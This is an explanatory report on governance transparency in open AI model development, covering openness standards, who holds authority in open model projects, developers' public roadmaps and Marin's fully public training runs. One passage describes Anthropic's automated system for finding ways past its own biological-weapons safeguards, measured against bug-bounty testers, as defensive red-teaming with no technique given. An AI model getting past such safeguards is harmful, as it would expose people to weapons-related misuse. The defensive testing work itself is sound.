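# Governance transparency in open AI model development: public roadmaps, decision records and release decisions

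## What is governance transparency, and how does it differ from publishing a model's weights?

Governance transparency in AI development means that outsiders can see who makes decisions, by what rules, on what evidence and for what reasons. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, lets outsiders run and modify the model but doesn't show them the choices behind it. A developer can publish the weights of a very capable model without explaining how it planned the work, who approved the release, or what result would have stopped it.

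### How developers make a language model

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of an open language model into pre-training, post-training and reuse after release. Before pre-training, a team decides the model's purpose, size and internal design, and collects and cleans a very large body of text. Pre-training then runs that text through the model, often for weeks or months, until the model can continue a passage plausibly. This stage uses most of the resources and produces a base model. In post-training, the team uses example answers and human ratings to teach the base model to follow instructions, and adds safeguards against harmful output. The team evaluates the model's abilities and hazards during both stages, before releasing it.

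Someone makes a consequential choice at each of these points. For the data, the team decides which languages and sources to include, what to filter out and whether to use copyrighted books. During pre-training, it decides how much computing power to use and what to do when a run goes wrong. In post-training, it chooses whose preferences to train on and which requests the model should refuse. For evaluation, it picks the tests and may also set a score that would count as too dangerous. The release decision covers whether, when, to whom and under what licence to make the weights available.

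Tests on the finished model can show the effect of such a choice but seldom what caused that effect. If a model writes poor Polish, the team may have left Polish out on purpose, found no good Polish text, or run a filter that accidentally discarded it.

### Open weights, full openness and open development

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer keeps private. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. Open development is a way of working in which a team, such as the Marin project's, makes its plans, experiments, failures and discussions public as they happen.

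| | What an outsider gets | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Final weights, usually with a short description | How the model behaves, and how it responds to modification | Training data, training code, and the decisions behind them |
| Fully open model | Weights, data, code and documentation | What the model learned from, and whether the code does what the developer says | Rejected options, the people who decided, the reasons for release |
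| Openly developed model | Plans, experiments and discussion as they occur | Whether a plan came before the result, and what the team tried and dropped | Private conversations and anything the team never posted |

James Landay, a director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls the first row "open distribution" in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), because the person who downloads the model still cannot see how the developer built it or what it learned from. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) gives an example of what the second row adds. Researchers took Olmo, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), inserted new information into its training data, and watched how the model memorised or forgot it. They could not have done this with the weights alone, because they needed the full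 dataset and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

Few prominent releases are fully open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the two on a common index of capability on 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison covers only publicly available models, so the gap to the labs' private models may be larger. The gap also varies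 by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the best open-weight model more than six months behind on cyber capabilities.

Use of open-weight models has grown quickly, though estimates differ. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that their share of traffic through Vercel's gateway, a service that passes requests to many different models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. That figure covers only one gateway, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a Mozilla figure of 20% of usage. More important for governance, the same article reports that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. When a developer withholds data and code, its choices become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model, so a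 few teams set defaults for a great many users.

The developer also cannot take those choices back. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that no one can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

In the summer of 2026, while politicians in Washington debated restrictions, companies signed an open letter defending open weights. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, counted 235 signatories by the end of a week. In the text published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argue that open models "increase transparency". The claim is reasonable for the behaviour of a finished model, since any researcher with the hardware can test it without asking the developer. Whether open models increase transparency about anything else depends on what a developer must publish along with the weights, which two standards define most precisely.

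### What the open source standards require

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the list of approved open-source software licences, also publishes the Open Source AI Definition. Under version 1.0 of the definition, as the Open Source Initiative sets it out, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and the developer must supply three things to make that possible:

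- data information, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system";
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system;
- the parameters, which include the weights.

The developer need not hand over data that it cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, but must describe them closely.

The definition's closest equivalent to a record of decisions is its data information requirement, under which a developer must state how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered the data. The developer need not say who chose the filter, what the alternatives were or why the team rejected them. Nor does the definition require a roadmap or reasons for release. These omissions are partly deliberate. In its FAQ to *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative treats responsible development and deployment as "a separate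 conversation". It also declines to certify individual systems. Volunteers who tried out the definition found that five models or model families passed, including OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, but the organisation presents those results as a learning exercise.

The second standard is finer-grained. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, list 17 components of a model and sort them into three cumulative classes:

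- Class III, "Open Model", covers the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model, together with the evaluation data.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper and intermediate checkpoints.

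A developer earns a class only by releasing every required component, nearly always under an open licence; the training datasets may carry any licence.

Two items in Class I come close to a history of the project. One is the research paper, which should convey "the genesis of the model and its evolution". The other is the set of training logs, which White and colleagues recommend in Class II and require in Class I. These machine-generated logs might show that the team stopped a run and resumed it with different settings, but not who ordered the change or what argument preceded it. A paper can supply some of that information, but its authors choose what to include and do so after the outcome is known. White and colleagues deliberately avoid prescribing a development process, and they contrast their framework with others that "attempt to dictate how model producers should build and train their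 models". Developers also classify their own models, and the framework relies on the community to dispute false claims.

A project can therefore fully meet either standard without publishing any decision records. Even Stanford HAI's demanding bar for a truly open model, Class I, doesn't require them. The current dispute is over whether a single definition of open source suits AI, and both sides judge openness by the artefacts a project releases. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the Open Source AI Definition "did not gain support" and prefers to measure openness component by component. An OECD paper likewise argues that "open source", a term from software, fits AI poorly and that openness comes in degrees.

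### Open artefacts, closed decisions, and the reverse

Ai2 releases OLMo's artefacts openly but makes decisions about the project in-house. OLMo passed the Open Source Initiative's trial, and outsiders can study its data and checkpoints. Yet Linåker and colleagues place it among projects in which a single institute directs the work and holds authority. An Ai2 developer told them that outside collaborations "need to be scoped out basically before we start working on something". Ai2 may explain a good deal in its papers, but neither standard requires it to say who settled a disputed point or which option was rejected.

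BLOOM was built by the BigScience workshop, where more than 1,000 volunteers joined working groups on data, modelling and organisation, so many outsiders saw and shaped the work as it happened. However, the licence restricts how people may use the model, so White and colleagues class BLOOM as "source-available", a grade below open. The Open Source Initiative's volunteers thought it would probably pass their assessment under different licence terms. BLOOM ranks below OLMo on a checklist of artefacts, although far more people outside the sponsoring organisation could see how it was developed.

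### Who has the final say

Linåker and colleagues give the best available account of who holds authority in these projects. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, mostly for 30 to 60 minutes each, and found five organisational models. They drew a first list of projects from heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face, then added community-driven projects they knew of because the list had none. One researcher coded each transcript by theme and a second reviewed the coding. They sought out mature projects with some open collaboration, so the sample probably leans towards openness, and its proportions are not reliable estimates for the field as a whole.

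| Organisational model | Examples | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Single company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company |
| Single research institute | Ai2's OLMo, AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, though partners and donors have influence |
| Several research organisations | OpenGPT-X, a consortium of ten German organisations | The partners, as their joint agreement provides |
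| Grassroots project with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik | A core group employed by the non-profit or close to it |
| Grassroots project with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Sometimes the company; at BigScience, Hugging Face's chief scientific officer |

Final authority is concentrated even in projects described as "grassroots". SpeakLeash has about 100 active members and some 3,500 passive ones on its Discord server, but its founders make the critical decisions about training. An EleutherAI developer said of the group's two widely used software libraries that the group values community input but that "we are the decision makers".

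The categories can also be hard to apply. Linåker and colleagues put Aya, a multilingual project run by the non-profit arm of the company Cohere, under non-profit sponsorship in their results and under company sponsorship in their discussion. If researchers who have interviewed a project's staff can classify its sponsor inconsistently, a user reading the download page is unlikely to work out who sponsors it.

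Linåker and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that most open language models follow a "develop-then-release" approach, with minimal collaboration before the weights are released. Their interviews are consistent with this but don't measure how common it is. Meta and Hugging Face involved few outsiders before releasing Llama and SmolLM. Across the sample, collaboration was selective during pre-training and post-training and broadened after release, when anyone could adapt the model, test it or report faults. Early collaboration is limited partly because training is expensive and a partner who joins late can disrupt the planned experiments, and partly because many organisations treat their training methods as a competitive asset. As a result, most outsiders get involved only after the developer has made the decisions they might have questioned.

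The interviews contain almost nothing on how developers weigh the dangers of a release. Linåker and colleagues call it striking that, apart from copyright and data licensing, safety and responsible practice were largely absent.

### Roadmaps, decision records and documented releases

Three instruments could show how a project is governed. The first is a public roadmap, a published, dated plan of what the project intends to build or decide, with its later changes. It draws on preregistration, the scientific practice of publishing a prediction or plan before the result is known, so that nobody can adjust it afterwards. Roadmaps are of most practical use to downstream users, such as a hospital or a software firm that builds a service on someone else's model and needs to know whether a successor is coming and on what terms. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it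 must go public*, write that "Access is not governance" and warn that a company like Meta can stop releasing models, or tighten the licence on future ones, whenever it likes. A roadmap would not bind Meta, but it would give users a dated statement to hold the company to.

A decision record states a decision, its date, the people responsible, the options, the evidence, the reasons and any dissent. A project's decision log is the ordered collection of these records. Researchers would use the log to learn why a team dropped a dataset or abandoned a method, which could spare them from repeating a failure that was never published. Regulators would use it to establish who knew what when something has gone wrong. A log that the developer could secretly rewrite after an accident would be of little use to them, so it has to be auditable, meaning that an independent person can check that it is unaltered,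 complete and consistent with other evidence.

A documented release decision applies the same form to the release itself, the one choice that nobody can reverse. It would state who approved the release, what evidence they had, and how they judged the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. It should also cover decisions not to release. The Open Source Initiative observes that with many open-weight models "both what is withheld and the rationale for withholding are unknown", and a developer could explain why it withheld something without releasing it. Regulators would want the evidence behind such a document, but members of the public, most of whom will never download a model or read its code, could at least read the reasons.

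## What must a public roadmap contain, and have AI developers kept to theirs?

Developers use the word "roadmap" for four things. A forecast is a prediction about something the developer only partly controls, such as how capable models will be next year. An intention is what a team currently plans to do but can change without breaking a promise. A commitment is a promise to act, subject to any conditions the developer stated at the time. An advertisement is a claim that attracts customers, investors or recruits, and it often describes something due "soon", which is too vague for anyone to show that the developer missed the deadline.

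### What makes a roadmap checkable

An outsider can compare a plan with what happened if the plan includes:

- A deliverable that people outside the project can download, read or test. For a model this includes the licence, because "we will open the model" could mean anything from free use by anyone to free use for research only.
- A date or a compute budget. A budget often suits research better, since a team may not know how long a run will take but does know how much hardware time it can spend. In Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), the non-profit reports that it extended one training run by 21 days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. Had Ai2 published that figure beforehand, it would have been a checkable plan.
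- An owner, meaning a person or team who answers for the result.
- The conditions under which the plan may change. These need to be conditions that others can observe. In February 2025 Elon Musk said that his company xAI would release the weights of Grok 2 once Grok 3 was mature and stable, which only xAI could judge.
- A dated history of changes that keeps the old wording. Without one, a developer can replace a missed deadline with a later one and leave no trace.

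*Open Source Software Sustainability Models* (Ye, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) profiled ten successful open-source software projects, most of them biomedical, and found that only a few published governance guidelines. One of the few, the medical imaging program 3D Slicer, also listed a development roadmap.

Projects that publish a roadmap tend to keep it where they already work. The non-profit 2i2c, which runs open computing infrastructure for member communities, used to set its priorities in internal team spaces. *Announcing our public roadmap for open development* explains that 2i2c moved its larger pieces of work to a public GitHub repository, where anyone can comment and members can pay to influence timing. ROOST, which builds open-source tools for online safety, describes a similar process. In *Open by Design*, Bertucio writes that technical leads propose a direction, users respond in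 public documents and open meetings, and a technical committee steps in if contributors can't agree. Both approaches produce a history of changes with almost no extra work, because the software that hosts the plan records edits and comments. Both are less specific about dates. The 2i2c roadmap lists current priorities and upcoming work, so it is a statement of intention. Among AI projects, Marin works the same way, with a public schedule for its training runs.

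### Promises and outcomes

The table compares prominent AI developers' plans with what followed. Anthropic's entries come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. The cases are too few and too different to show how often developers keep to their plans.

| Promise | Made | Due | Outcome | Reason given for any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: open future versions of Muse Spark (a "hope") | April 2026 | No date | Muse Spark Open weights out on 15 October 2026 | No change |
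| Meta: release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 | 10 August 2026 | Within weeks | Out after about nine weeks, apparently as Muse Spark Open | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI: release an open-weight reasoning model | 31 March 2025 | Within months; later, mid-July | Out on 5 August 2025 | June: an unexpected research result. July: more safety tests |
| xAI: release the weights of Grok 2 | February 2025 | When Grok 3 was stable, probably within months | Out in August 2025 | No fixed date to change |
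| Ai2: add to the Olmo 3 family | November 2025 | End of 2025 | Olmo 3.1 out on 12 December 2025 | No change |
| Ai2: research on "scaled pretraining" | 7 May 2026 | No date | New training software in October 2026 | No change announced |
| Anthropic: internal report on data retention | 19 February 2026 | 1 April 2026 | Complete on 29 March | No change |
| Anthropic: policy proposals for governments | 19 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July | No change |
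| Anthropic: estimate the cost of extreme security | 2 April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | Complete on 30 September | Resources went to broader security work |
| Anthropic: beat outside testers at breaking its safeguards | 19 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Complete on 6 October 2026 | No change |
| Anthropic: check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 19 February 2026 | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; goal retired on 19 October | One check found nothing new; the company is rethinking its alignment goals |

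OpenAI's case is the simplest. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of gpt-oss twice, in public posts that each gave a reason. In July, before the planned launch, he wrote that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were released. Readers could later compare that reason with the safety assessment OpenAI published alongside the model.

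### Meta's changes of policy

Meta has changed its position on openness several times since 2024, and outsiders have to piece the changes together from essays and press coverage. In July 2024, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* that open release was good for developers, Meta and the world. He also forecast that Meta's Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry starting in 2025, but they did not. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) describes Meta as having struggled to keep up with closed rivals.

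A year after the first essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which Nolan (2025) took as a sign that the company might scale back its open releases. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Fortune (2026) called it more proprietary than rivals' paid models because Meta offered outside access only to selected partners. It also reported that Meta hoped to open future versions.

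In 2025, Zuckerberg said he was worried about the risk from very capable systems. The Next Web (2026) favored a commercial explanation for the closure, that Meta wanted to keep its technical advances from competitors while it caught up. Either motive fits the public statements, and a decision record from April could have shown which one Meta's leaders discussed.

Meta changed its policy again on 10 August 2026. It released a small model, Muse Glimmer, under what ABC News calls a "permissive" licence, and Zuckerberg published another essay in favour of open source, this time warning against concentrated control of advanced AI. The Chinese news portal Sina reported in *扎克伯格发6500字长文谈AI* (2026) that the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 would follow in the coming weeks.

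On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats as a reversal. It is probably the model Meta promised in August, but this is hard to confirm because the text of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) never identifies the weights as version 1.2. Only the file name of an image links that number to the release. The licence has "limited commercial terms", so it is narrower than Glimmer's. If the August promise was to publish weights, Meta kept it. A developer who had expected Glimmer's terms could reasonably be disappointed, but because Meta had not specified the licence, neither side could prove what terms had been promised. In the same announcement, Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon".

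### The future of Olmo

Ai2 has a good record of keeping short-term promises. When it released Olmo 3 in November 2025, a team member wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that additions would come before the end of the year, and Olmo 3.1 arrived three weeks later.

Ai2's long-range plans are less clear. In Ai2's *Open by design*, published on 7 May 2026, Olmo research lead Iz Beltagy listed "scaled pretraining" among the team's planned research. In June, press reports said that Ai2 would stop training Olmo models from scratch. The two are hard to reconcile, and later evidence doesn't resolve the conflict. In October Ai2 released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. Ai2 might have built it to train another large model of its own or for outside researchers to use. Ai2's news listing for August to November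 2026 includes neither a new general-purpose Olmo model nor a notice that the series has ended.

The answer matters because Olmo is unusual in having training data that outsiders can inspect. If Ai2 adapted another laboratory's open-weight model, the result would inherit training data that outsiders may be unable to inspect. That would fit poorly with the purpose of the $152 million that the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA awarded Ai2 in 2025. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* describes that purpose as developing "truly open AI models" that build on Olmo. Ai2 could avoid the problem by continuing from its own earlier models. Researchers who rely on Olmo's data have no dated plan showing which approach to expect.

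### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic, which doesn't release the weights of its Claude models, has published the most detailed roadmap of any major AI developer. It introduced the roadmap in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The roadmap sets goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (keeping the models themselves from causing harm) and public policy. It does not include launch dates or planned capabilities for new models.

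Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to reporting on its roadmap goals more than to meeting them. Anthropic promises to maintain the roadmap, report whether it meets the goals, keep past versions online, and discuss changes and missed goals in its periodic risk reports. The goals themselves are "not hard commitments", though Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it cannot achieve it.

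By late November 2026, Anthropic had logged twelve dated updates to its roadmap. Five report completed goals and two add new ones. The rest record a postponed deadline, a topic dropped without a replacement goal, a rewording, a retired goal and a corrected typo in a date. Anthropic keeps the original wording in an archive, *Previous goals*, so readers can check each update against it.

In February Anthropic said it would update Claude's public constitution, the document describing how it wants its models to behave, within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July it "clarified" that the 90 days run from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Deployment normally comes after the internal change, so the new wording gives Anthropic more time. The change may be sensible, since a text that has shaped no deployed model matters less to the public, but it loosens the goal, which the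 word "clarified" does not convey.

Anthropic came closest to admitting failure on the constitution goal, which was due on 1 October and which it retired on 19 October. The company had kept the document current and tested its models against it, but its attempts to break its own safety arguments were less extensive than it had intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The checks may have been redundant, or they may not have been sensitive enough to find problems, and the update contains no figures that would help a reader decide which.

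Some successes are easier to assess. Anthropic set out to build an automated system to find ways past its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It reports that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons safeguards, and tied in the other. Anthropic had stated the test in February, so it could not choose an easier one afterwards, but it ran the test and marked the result itself.

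The roadmap does well on the criteria above for dates and history, but less well on ownership. The archived goals name no individual owner, although a Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for implementing the policy as a whole. Some deliverables will be easier for outsiders to check than others. Anyone will be able to read the proposal on embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to publish by 15 December 2026, but few people outside the company will be able to check whether it has met its July 2027 goal of achieving "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

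### The case against publishing plans

Developers worry that a public roadmap will reveal their plans to competitors. Anthropic redacts its own roadmap, citing intellectual property and the risk of helping attackers, but gives the full version to its board and all full-time employees. The roadmap also omits the plans that rivals would most like to see, so publishing it doesn't show that disclosing those plans would be harmless. A compute budget could reveal how large the next model will be. But a release date and a licence reveal much less about method, and companies announce releases in advance when it suits them. OpenAI announced its open-weight model four months ahead and Meta announced Muse Spark 1.2 two months ahead, both in a highly competitive market. Concern about competitors is a reason to withhold technical detail and perhaps compute budgets, but a poor reason to withhold the release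 date, the licence terms or the name of the person responsible.

A roadmap may also create expectations the developer cannot meet, and Anthropic's earlier experience gives this worry some support. Its previous policy had firmer requirements, and its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of its compliance. One set of evaluations had finished three days late, which the company said had allowed better testing. The strict deadline had put pressure on staff to rush, so the company extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

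Version 3 went further in that direction, and commentators disagree about whether it should have. The research organisation GovAI concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, but it fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, and that calling roadmap items "public goals" does not help. Both have a point, because they are judging different things. A soft goal is a reasonable way to describe research that may fail, but a poor substitute for a rule about when a company will hold back a dangerous model.

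Developers can also limit false expectations by saying how likely they are to succeed. Anthropic attached a level of confidence to several goals. It had only "moderate confidence" in the automated testing system, which it finished almost three months early. It was "highly confident" of completing the data retention report, which it finished three days early. With enough of these forecasts and results, outsiders could learn how far to trust the company's estimates.

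Plans in AI become false quickly, but a plan that changes can still be useful if the developer dates the change and explains it. Such changes are unavoidable in research because a team cannot know in advance how its experiments will turn out, and Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes on exploratory work rather than the final model. When Anthropic postponed its study of extreme security in May, it said that it had moved resources to security improvements across the company, and that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it was planning to run some systems in isolated environments in the near future. An outsider can learn from those two entries what the company prioritised and how its view of a difficult problem developed. Meta's policy changed at least as much over a longer period, but Meta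 left no comparable record.

Such an explanation is still the developer's own account, and its timing affects how much weight it deserves. Anthropic announced the May postponement ten days before the deadline, when it could still have met the date or been held to it, but retired the constitution goal eighteen days after its deadline, when it already knew whether it had met it.

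## How does a lab carry out a whole training run in public?

Anthropic chooses when to update its roadmap and how to explain each change. Marin has less freedom to do that, because outsiders can watch its training runs before anyone knows the results. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024 to build language models in public. All of Marin's full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit that aims to bring advanced AI to academic researchers.

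### One experiment from start to finish

Marin's guidelines for contributors set out how an experiment should run. One of their examples is a comparison of three optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. The steps would be:

1. Someone opens an issue, a numbered discussion page on the code-hosting site GitHub. The issue describes the three optimisers, the size of model, the amount of text and the measurements that will decide between them. One named person is responsible for it.
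2. The issue states a hypothesis, for instance that optimiser A will be faster. The guidelines treat this as a preregistration.
3. The responsible person submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before the project adopts it. The code must include a very small test and a dry run of the full experiment, so that reviewers can see the estimated cost.
4. Reviewers judge the code and the result of the small test.
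5. If they approve, the full experiment runs. Anyone can follow its measurements live through a link in the issue.
6. The team adds the results and its analysis to the issue, along with comments on how its thinking changed.

The most important live measurement is usually training loss. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln(*p*). A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. Training loss is the average over a large batch of tokens, so it falls as the model gets better at predicting text.

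An issue that goes through all six steps contains most of a decision record. The guidelines don't require anyone to record dissent, though a reviewer can express it in the comments. The guidelines also depend on people choosing to follow them, but Marin hopes that an AI agent will eventually help enforce them.

Some of the results are inconclusive. In Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, an index of experiments and their conclusions, the entry for one data filter records an apparent improvement with the comment "this seems like a loose end". A conventional research paper would probably omit such a result, but another group might want to investigate it further.

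The record is also very large. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) links to GitHub issues numbered above 10,000, a count that includes pull requests. Open Athena provides a tool, mumwelt, for asking questions about the record. Without such help, an outsider could spend a long time looking for the page that explains a particular choice Marin made.

### What the public saw when Marin 32B went wrong

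In the summer of 2025, Marin trained a 32-billion-parameter model with almost the same recipe that had worked for its earlier 8-billion-parameter model. On most days only one person kept the run going, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

The model was learning well, but its loss kept spiking, meaning that it suddenly became worse at predicting text and then recovered. Liang posted the loss chart publicly. Some people replied that the run was doomed, while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The team tried a series of remedies, which Marin describes in its retrospective on the run:

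| Training step | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Tighten the limit on gradients, the signals that tell the model how to change | Spikes continued |
| About 72,200 | Cap unusually large changes to the weights | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
| Before 80,000 | Skip updates that look abnormal, on a tip from the researcher Luca Soldaini | Spikes continued |
| Restart from 80,000 | Rebuild the optimiser's internal state | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
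| Restart from 80,000 | Switch to another optimiser, Muon | Promising at first, then the loss rose |
| Restart from 80,000 | Add QK-Norm, which keeps the model's attention calculations within a stable range | Spikes stopped |

Public scrutiny produced useful suggestions but no clear diagnosis. Other labs had already reported that QK-Norm prevented spikes, and the team knew about it but had thought it unnecessary. The record is probably more useful to the next team that trains a model of this size, because it shows five remedies that failed as well as the one that worked.

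A different fault appeared during the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining, when the team reduces the size of each update and adds higher-quality text. The model did well on most tests but scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems. The team discovered that it had accidentally trained the model on GSM8k's test questions. It had already changed its code to leave out the file containing them, but the cluster still held an older copy of the dataset.

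Training on test questions normally raises a score, but here it seems to have lowered it, because the leaked questions were in a different format and the model had learned to treat the test's format as unlikely. The team wrote, "We cheated badly". It also found that its method of shuffling the data was probably grouping similar documents together.

The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the cooldown with cleaner maths data and a better shuffle. The GSM8k score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. The abandoned attempt had used about 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as the final model. Someone with only the final weights could not discover any of this, because the released model was not built from the failed cooldown.

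Outsiders can also check whether the team learned from its mistake. The retrospective mentions new checks against contamination, and *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes the ones Marin used for a much larger run a year later. Starting from 25 trillion tokens, the team searched for exact 13-word matches with benchmark questions and removed every flagged document, about 13.7 billion tokens in total. Exact matching will miss a reworded question, but the code is public, so a critic can identify the rule that needs changing.

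### Forecasting a run before it starts

Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team more or less guessed the 32B model's settings. By the end of that run, he writes, Marin had nearly reached the limit of what one full-time person could do with borrowed machines. Marin joined Open Athena in 2025 and set out to make large runs predictable.

It does this with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on. A common version is:

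L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other five values by fitting the formula to the results of many small runs. Two of the terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain however large they became. To forecast a large run, the team puts the planned numbers of parameters and tokens into the fitted formula.

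Marin tested its approach with Delphi, a family of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. The largest has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The team published a forecast of that model's final loss that used 300 times less compute than the run itself and was accurate to within 0.2%, according to the model card for a smaller Delphi model, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

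Publishing the predicted loss before the result is known prevents a team from trying several curve-fitting formulas, dropping a few small runs that don't fit, and reporting whichever version came closest. The forecast also helps outsiders spot problems, since a large gap between the expected and actual loss might mean that the code or the data contains an error.

The next test was a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the forecast loss as 2.252. In the usual units, this means giving the correct next token a probability of about 10.5%. Hall reports that the result was within 1% of the forecast, and according to a summary published with Liang's post, the model beat it. The final loss was therefore probably between 2.23 and 2.25.

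Even a 1% error can represent a substantial difference in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If doubling the compute cut the loss by 3%, for example, a 1% error would be equivalent to a quarter more compute. It would help if forecasters also published a margin of error in advance, so that readers knew what would count as a miss. Such a margin is hard to estimate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found in a simulation that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers extend a scaling law to much larger runs.

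The choice of small runs can also mislead. Many teams use the same ratio of training tokens to parameters in all their small runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes it hard to separate the effect of a larger model from the effect of more text. Success at one ratio is therefore weak evidence about another. Delphi's largest model trained on 24 tokens per parameter, while a later Marin model, Snowball, trained on about 5,000 per active parameter. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Snowball still came within 1% of its target. This is better evidence for Marin's method than another run like Delphi would have been.

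Even a perfect forecast of loss leaves much unknown about what the model will be able to do. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks on which performance levels off or gets worse with scale while the overall loss improves smoothly. Marin does forecast some abilities, including coding and maths, by predicting the probabilities a model will assign to correct answers and then converting them into test scores. It needs the extra step because small models score near chance on many of these tests even while these probabilities are improving.

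### The 535B run

In August 2026 Marin began its largest run so far, training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters. The model uses 23 billion of them for each token, hence its name, 535B-A23B. The team had 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and planned to train on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, 25 times as many as Delphi's largest model took.

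Hall writes that the team's tasks before launch included the small runs needed to register a forecast. The team used runs 300 times smaller than the full run to predict the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many different sources. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) links to the predicted score on GitHub but doesn't state it. On 3 September Hall wrote that the run was "lining up with our predictions".

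Pretraining was due to end on 1 December and ended on 5 November. Dial later described a plan for about 80 days of training and 15 days of buffer, so the public date probably included some slack. Dial also published a chart of the training loss over the whole run. The chart shows loss on the training data, but the forecast was for Paloma, so readers have to check the forecast by comparing the number on GitHub with the finished model's Paloma score. This is harder to follow than the 129B forecast, which Liang gave as a single number in a public post.

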